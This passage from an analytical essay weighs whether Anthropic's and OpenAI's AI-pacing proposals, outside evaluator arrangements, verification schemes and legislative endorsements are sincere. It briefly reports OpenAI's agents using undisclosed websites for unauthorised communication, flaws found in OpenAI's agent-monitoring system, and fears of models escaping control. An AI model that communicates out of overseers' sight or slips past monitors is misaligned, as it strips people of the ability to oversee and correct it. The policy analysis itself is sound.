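OpenAI and Anthropic both keep that power. OpenAI's pilots end after weeks or months, and Transluce's broader assessment in early 2027 depends on terms the two have not finalised. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom after its current review. In each case, an evaluator that hopes for better terms has a reason to be gentle. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

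The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that a company can have this influence without a veto. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They then changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually got, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a fear of deterring companies from inviting investigators after serious incidents. A clause guaranteeing future access whatever the evaluators found would reduce that fear. Neither company has announced one, although the open letter's signatories asked for this kind of protection.

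A common scale would make these schemes easier to compare. AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage now leads and that promotes AI auditing, defines four "AI Assurance Levels" in its framework *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The levels run from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Transluce's six weeks with selected tests belong near the bottom. METR's team at Anthropic could move towards the middle if it stays for years, but a handful of people who depend on the company's own records cannot rule out deliberate deception. Insincere companies have the most to lose from the highest level, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered it.

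### What the assessors have published so far

By late November 2026 the new arrangements had produced little that outsiders could use to judge them. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, after its team had moved in, but it described both as external reviews, which it had also done for earlier Anthropic reports. On 22 October METR and Redwood published their summary of the summer exercise at OpenAI, which revealed flaws in the company's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI allowed this criticism to be published, which counts in its favour. But it had told the evaluators that it had already patched the flaws in its live safeguards, a claim they had not verified, so publication was less damaging than news of an unsolved problem would have been.

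Transluce's pilot runs from early December into January, so its report can't appear before 2027. Readers can then check how many of Transluce's requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions changed the report's conclusions. The follow-up planned for early 2027 will test OpenAI's claim that it means to deepen these relationships. If Transluce then gets access to the models and employees it asks for, Altman's promise will look late but sincere. Another six weeks on the same terms would support Korbak's reading. The equivalent test for Anthropic will come when METR first wants to publish inside information about the company that Anthropic would rather keep quiet.

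## AI proposals that depend on rivals or governments agreeing

Anthropic needed only METR's consent to admit METR. Other proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI can take effect only if rival companies, Congress or foreign governments agree. A company that expects them to refuse can make such a proposal without expecting to have to carry it out.

| Proposal | Who must agree | Cost to the companies if they do | What the companies did meanwhile |
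|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | The US government, then others | Very little at first | OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack |
| Amodei's industry coordination, September 2026 | Rival companies and the US government | Slower development, though rivals slow down too | Anthropic admitted METR |
| Amodei's global coordination, September 2026 | Governments, including China's | Slower development under international checks | The same |
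| OpenAI's national rules, September 2026 | Congress and the president | Tests, outside assessments and incident reports | OpenAI backed four California bills |

### A letter asking for the means to slow down

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. The blogger thezvi reproduces their letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and stresses that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By one early count using staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

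Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. If the US government had agreed at once, officials would have started work on the tools and neither company would have had to change its plans. The endorsements are therefore weak evidence of how either company would react to an actual limit.

thezvi admires the wording because people could sign whether or not they thought a slowdown was necessary, and whatever they believed about the risks. That helps a petition, but it also makes sincere and insincere supporters harder to tell apart. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, called the letter "softpedaling". He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while many signatories had in mind machines that replace humanity.

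Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that helps write a petition can leave out terms it would dislike. But Altman's talks with the White House suggest that OpenAI thought the proposal might be accepted.

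The signatures are better evidence of what the employees believe. OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders endorsed the claim that their companies' products might escape human control, even though that is awkward to tell investors.

### Amodei's second and third steps

In September Amodei went further and asked for the slowdown itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take long enough to make their models safe and have outside evaluators confirm it, not that they halt training. His first step was the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised without waiting for anyone else. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic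 governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the second step could include limits on the computing power companies use for training, or on their use of AI to improve AI. Companies could also agree on checkpoints, so that a model able to break into software at a certain rate would have to pass safety tests before its developer went further.

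Companies that made such a deal on their own might break American antitrust law. Courts treat an agreement between competitors as illegal, whatever its motive, if its only purpose is to restrict output. Amodei therefore asked for government mediation or a waiver of the antitrust rules. Companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables face less legal risk.

Legal limits on agreements between competitors give an honest company a real reason to wait, but a dishonest company can use them as an excuse. They don't stop a company from slowing down by itself. Anthropic had promised to do that if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge in February. It now proposes to slow down alongside its competitors, which would put it at less of a disadvantage and may never happen.

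*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed "variations" of the plan within hours. Their quick support made it more likely that rivals would agree to something, but it committed nobody to a particular limit. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has said that a credible pause would need several well-resourced companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic could draft answers to those last three points and submit them to the government without any rival's consent. An insincere company would rather leave them open, because a workable draft would make the proposal easier to accept.

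One condition is especially loose. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. If that lead were eight months, it would be too short for the extra year or two he wants, and the third step would have to supply the remaining time.

There is no agreed way to measure a lead in AI. Bauschard points out that one country might have the best models while another leads in robotics or in using AI in factories. A company that chooses its own measure can decide how much slowing is safe, much as the European Union could decide whether other countries' emissions cuts were "comparable". A firmer proposal would name the measure and an outsider to apply it.

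### The answers from Washington and Beijing

President Trump refused to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins." In late September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

Amodei could have expected a refusal, since the administration had long favoured light regulation and American technological leadership. But in July Fortune (2026) reported that officials had spent two months restricting some advanced models and selectively releasing others, with few clear rules. Export controls had led to the suspension of two of Anthropic's own models for several weeks. A government that had intervened in this way might have accepted a more orderly system of limits, so a refusal was likely but not certain.

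The Chinese state newspaper China Daily wrote that the proposal was meant to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies in the United States and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list. The comparison is partly unfair, because Amodei's third step does include authoritarian governments, but China might be joining a system whose standards American companies had already written.

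Amodei's language made acceptance harder still. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that Beijing would negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". According to The Decoder, Amodei's earlier essay from June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to wall itself off from autocracies.

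Amodei argued for the export controls in both June and September and seems to want them for their own sake. A sceptic could call them a joker, meaning a condition included to make the other side refuse, but the term doesn't quite fit. He may have expected a refusal without needing one, like the American government when it proposed the Baruch Plan.

China made its own proposal on 17 July 2026, when Xi Jinping called in a speech for a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance. The United States prefers light regulation and was unlikely to agree, so China too risked little by making this offer. But China has some reason to mean it. Chinese standards officials have acknowledged that AI might escape human control, and China Daily urged the two countries to cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone.

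In late September the U.S. and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The American side also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and expected the next exchange by November, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Each government can use such a channel to warn the other about an accident, but not to check what the other leaves out. China Daily's appeal for cooperation, as Tom's Hardware quotes it, also includes no offer to let foreigners inspect Chinese AI systems.

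### Why a rival's warning can look like a trick

China Daily's reaction resembles the problem in the 2026 paper *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*. In the model, two competing AI labs each have a private system that warns of danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives a warning from its rival has to consider that the rival may be exaggerating to slow it down.

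The paper finds that labs that fear losing their place in the race set their risk threshold for acting too high, so even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. It also finds that a lab that discloses only its most alarming evidence can damage trust in everything it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

An invented example, simpler than the paper's model, shows how much suspicion can matter. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious danger. An honest rival would warn of it 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. A manipulative rival would warn of it 90% of the time either way.

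| What the receiving lab believes about its rival | Its estimate of the danger after a warning |
|---|---|
| Certainly honest | 69% |
| As likely to be manipulative as honest | 31% |
| The same, but the lab can detect 80% of a manipulative rival's false warnings | 62% |

In the last row, the lab can now check most of what its rival tells it, which restores most of the warning's effect even though the lab trusts the rival no more than before.

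Outsiders can check only part of Amodei's warning. METR, OpenAI and Hugging Face have each published an account of the July attack. OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate its own failure, so a Chinese official could believe a good deal of this evidence without trusting Anthropic. But outsiders can't check Amodei's prediction that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he reached this forecast. If he published the tests and assumptions behind it, rivals could repeat the tests on their own models.

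### What inspectors could check today

Even governments that wanted an agreement would struggle to verify parts of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that most of the methods it examines need years of research. But physical access can often substitute for missing technology, and inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three rely on people and need relatively little preparation. The other three rely on features built into AI chips or on devices attached to them, and a determined government could probably get around these until researchers improve them.

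The table combines examples from both papers.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they are | Now | Governments must open their data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Many kinds of violation | Soon | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
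| Limits on data flowing in and out of groups of chips | That the groups are not combining for a large training run | After minor changes to existing technology | Inspectors need continuing physical access |
| Secure processors that monitor AI chips | What the chips are doing | Under two years to design and test one version | The devices must resist tampering |
| Repeating part of a declared computation | Whether a data centre's records are accurate | After further research | Both sides must trust the computers that repeat it |
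| Chips that report their own location | Where the chips are | After chip security improves | Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |

To enforce Amodei's proposed limit on using AI to improve AI, inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing, which they can't learn from a chip count or a camera in a data centre. They would also have to rule out hidden facilities. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small sites.

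Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment. Evaluators inside Anthropic could do much of what Baker and colleagues expect from interviews, since they can ask staff whether the company kept to a limit. But the Chinese government has little reason to trust METR, an American nonprofit, and METR's team can't search for data centres elsewhere.

These gaps make some offers less risky. Suppose a government gains credit worth 1 by offering a verified slowdown and would lose 20 if the slowdown took effect (the numbers are invented). If there is a 10% chance that its rival agrees, the expected loss is 2, which is more than the gain, so the government makes no offer. If there is also only a one-in-four chance that the verification tools will be ready in time, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and the offer becomes worth making. A promise to slow down "once it can be verified"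 therefore deserves less credit than a promise to admit inspectors who could start next month.

The July letter's request for Washington's help in closing these gaps is reasonable, but companies needn't wait for it. Baker and colleagues suggest voluntary pilot programmes and teams that try to defeat the proposed methods. Brundage's model is the joint Soviet-American experiment on nuclear tests, and he would start with pilots in industry before rival militaries tested each other's systems. A company could invite foreign engineers to count the chips in one of its data centres and check the power meters against its records. The company would risk some embarrassment, but everyone would learn whether the method worked.

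### Companies that ask for laws

On 9 September OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned in December. The company wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting for the most advanced systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it also wanted evaluations that a model would have to pass before release. These evaluations could hurt OpenAI the most, because failing one would delay a product.

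OpenAI had little reason to expect a law that quickly. Congress had never enacted a national framework for AI and had about three months left to pass one. OpenAI's post did not name a federal bill, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), so readers could not tell which bill the company would accept. The company also urgently needed good publicity, since Reuters had just reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication.

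On the same day, OpenAI backed four California bills. It admitted that it had not endorsed some of them before and said the recent jump in AI capabilities had changed its mind. The legislature had already sent all four to Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed two that day. OpenAI's support could still have influenced his decisions, but it came too late to help the bills through the legislature.

The bills also differ in what they would cost OpenAI:

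- **SB 813** tells a state agency to set criteria for designating independent organisations that can evaluate AI risks. Developers don't have to hire them.
- **AB 1405** sets up a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence. From 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers.
- **AB 1864** requires companies that make or supply synthetic DNA to screen for dangerous sequences. The burden falls on them, not on AI developers.
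- **SB 1119** requires operators of companion chatbots to assess risks to children and undergo independent audits.

Newsom signed the first two. They may become valuable if later laws require audits, because Gujarat's experience shows how much audits depend on the auditor's independence. For now, an insincere developer could support them without giving up much. If SB 1119 covered OpenAI's own products, the company's endorsement of it would be the most revealing of the four, because OpenAI would be inviting audits that it would have to undergo.

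A company's requests to legislators while a bill can still be amended are better evidence of its sincerity than its public endorsements, and the two can differ. Baker and colleagues cite 2024 reporting that technology lobbyists had apparently reversed a push for regulation in Congress by arguing that strict rules would help China. Sceptics of OpenAI's change of position should therefore compare its September post with its lobbying disclosures and its letters to the bills' sponsors. If it asked for weaker audit rules in the spring, its praise for the finished law is less convincing.

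OpenAI also promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. This leaves open whether it would later want a federal law to override them. If so, its request could leave it with fewer rules to follow.

### Whether the companies want a yes

Critics make two accusations that are hard to reconcile. One is that the proposals are publicity and the companies are counting on a refusal. The other is that the companies want the proposals accepted because they would profit.

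Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Il Foglio thinks Anthropic accepted evaluators so that governments would impose the same burden on its competitors. It uses the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which describes rules supported by both moralists and people who profit from them, and says that here one person is both. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* expects heavy regulation to strangle new companies.

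A company that would profit from a slowdown wants others to agree to it. By the definition used here, its offer may be sincere even if its motives are selfish, provided it would also accept the inspections. The charge of self-interest is therefore mainly a reason to worry about the terms of an agreement. The charge that the proposal is publicity does bear on sincerity, but evidence that Anthropic would gain from acceptance weakens it.

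The main evidence that Anthropic is sincere is what it did without conditions. It gave the outside evaluator METR access, and evaluators who can talk to its staff would make a future limit harder to evade. Amodei also asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023, long before Anthropic had a lead to protect. The American Conservative quotes him as saying that regulating every American frontier company is the most effective way to slow down. Such a law would bind Anthropic too and need no antitrust waiver. OpenAI asked Congress to confine the new duties to a few large developers, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to drive out start-ups.

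By contrast, the measures that would cost the companies most all depend on others agreeing. Seven months before it proposed a collective slowdown, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause. The Decoder reports that Anthropic released a powerful new model, Claude Fable 5, in the same week that the outlet covered Amodei's June essay. OpenAI did pause some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, at real expense, but it was responding to its own failure. It then backed bills whose text was already settled and gave its evaluators less access than Altman had promised.

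Anthropic probably does want American companies to slow down together. There is less reason to think it expected Beijing to agree, and OpenAI's intentions are harder to judge. Congress could learn more by drafting a law with the checkpoints and independent evaluators that both companies say they want, but without the antitrust exemption that critics find suspicious. If Anthropic lobbied against that law, the critics who see a cartel would have much better evidence than they have now.
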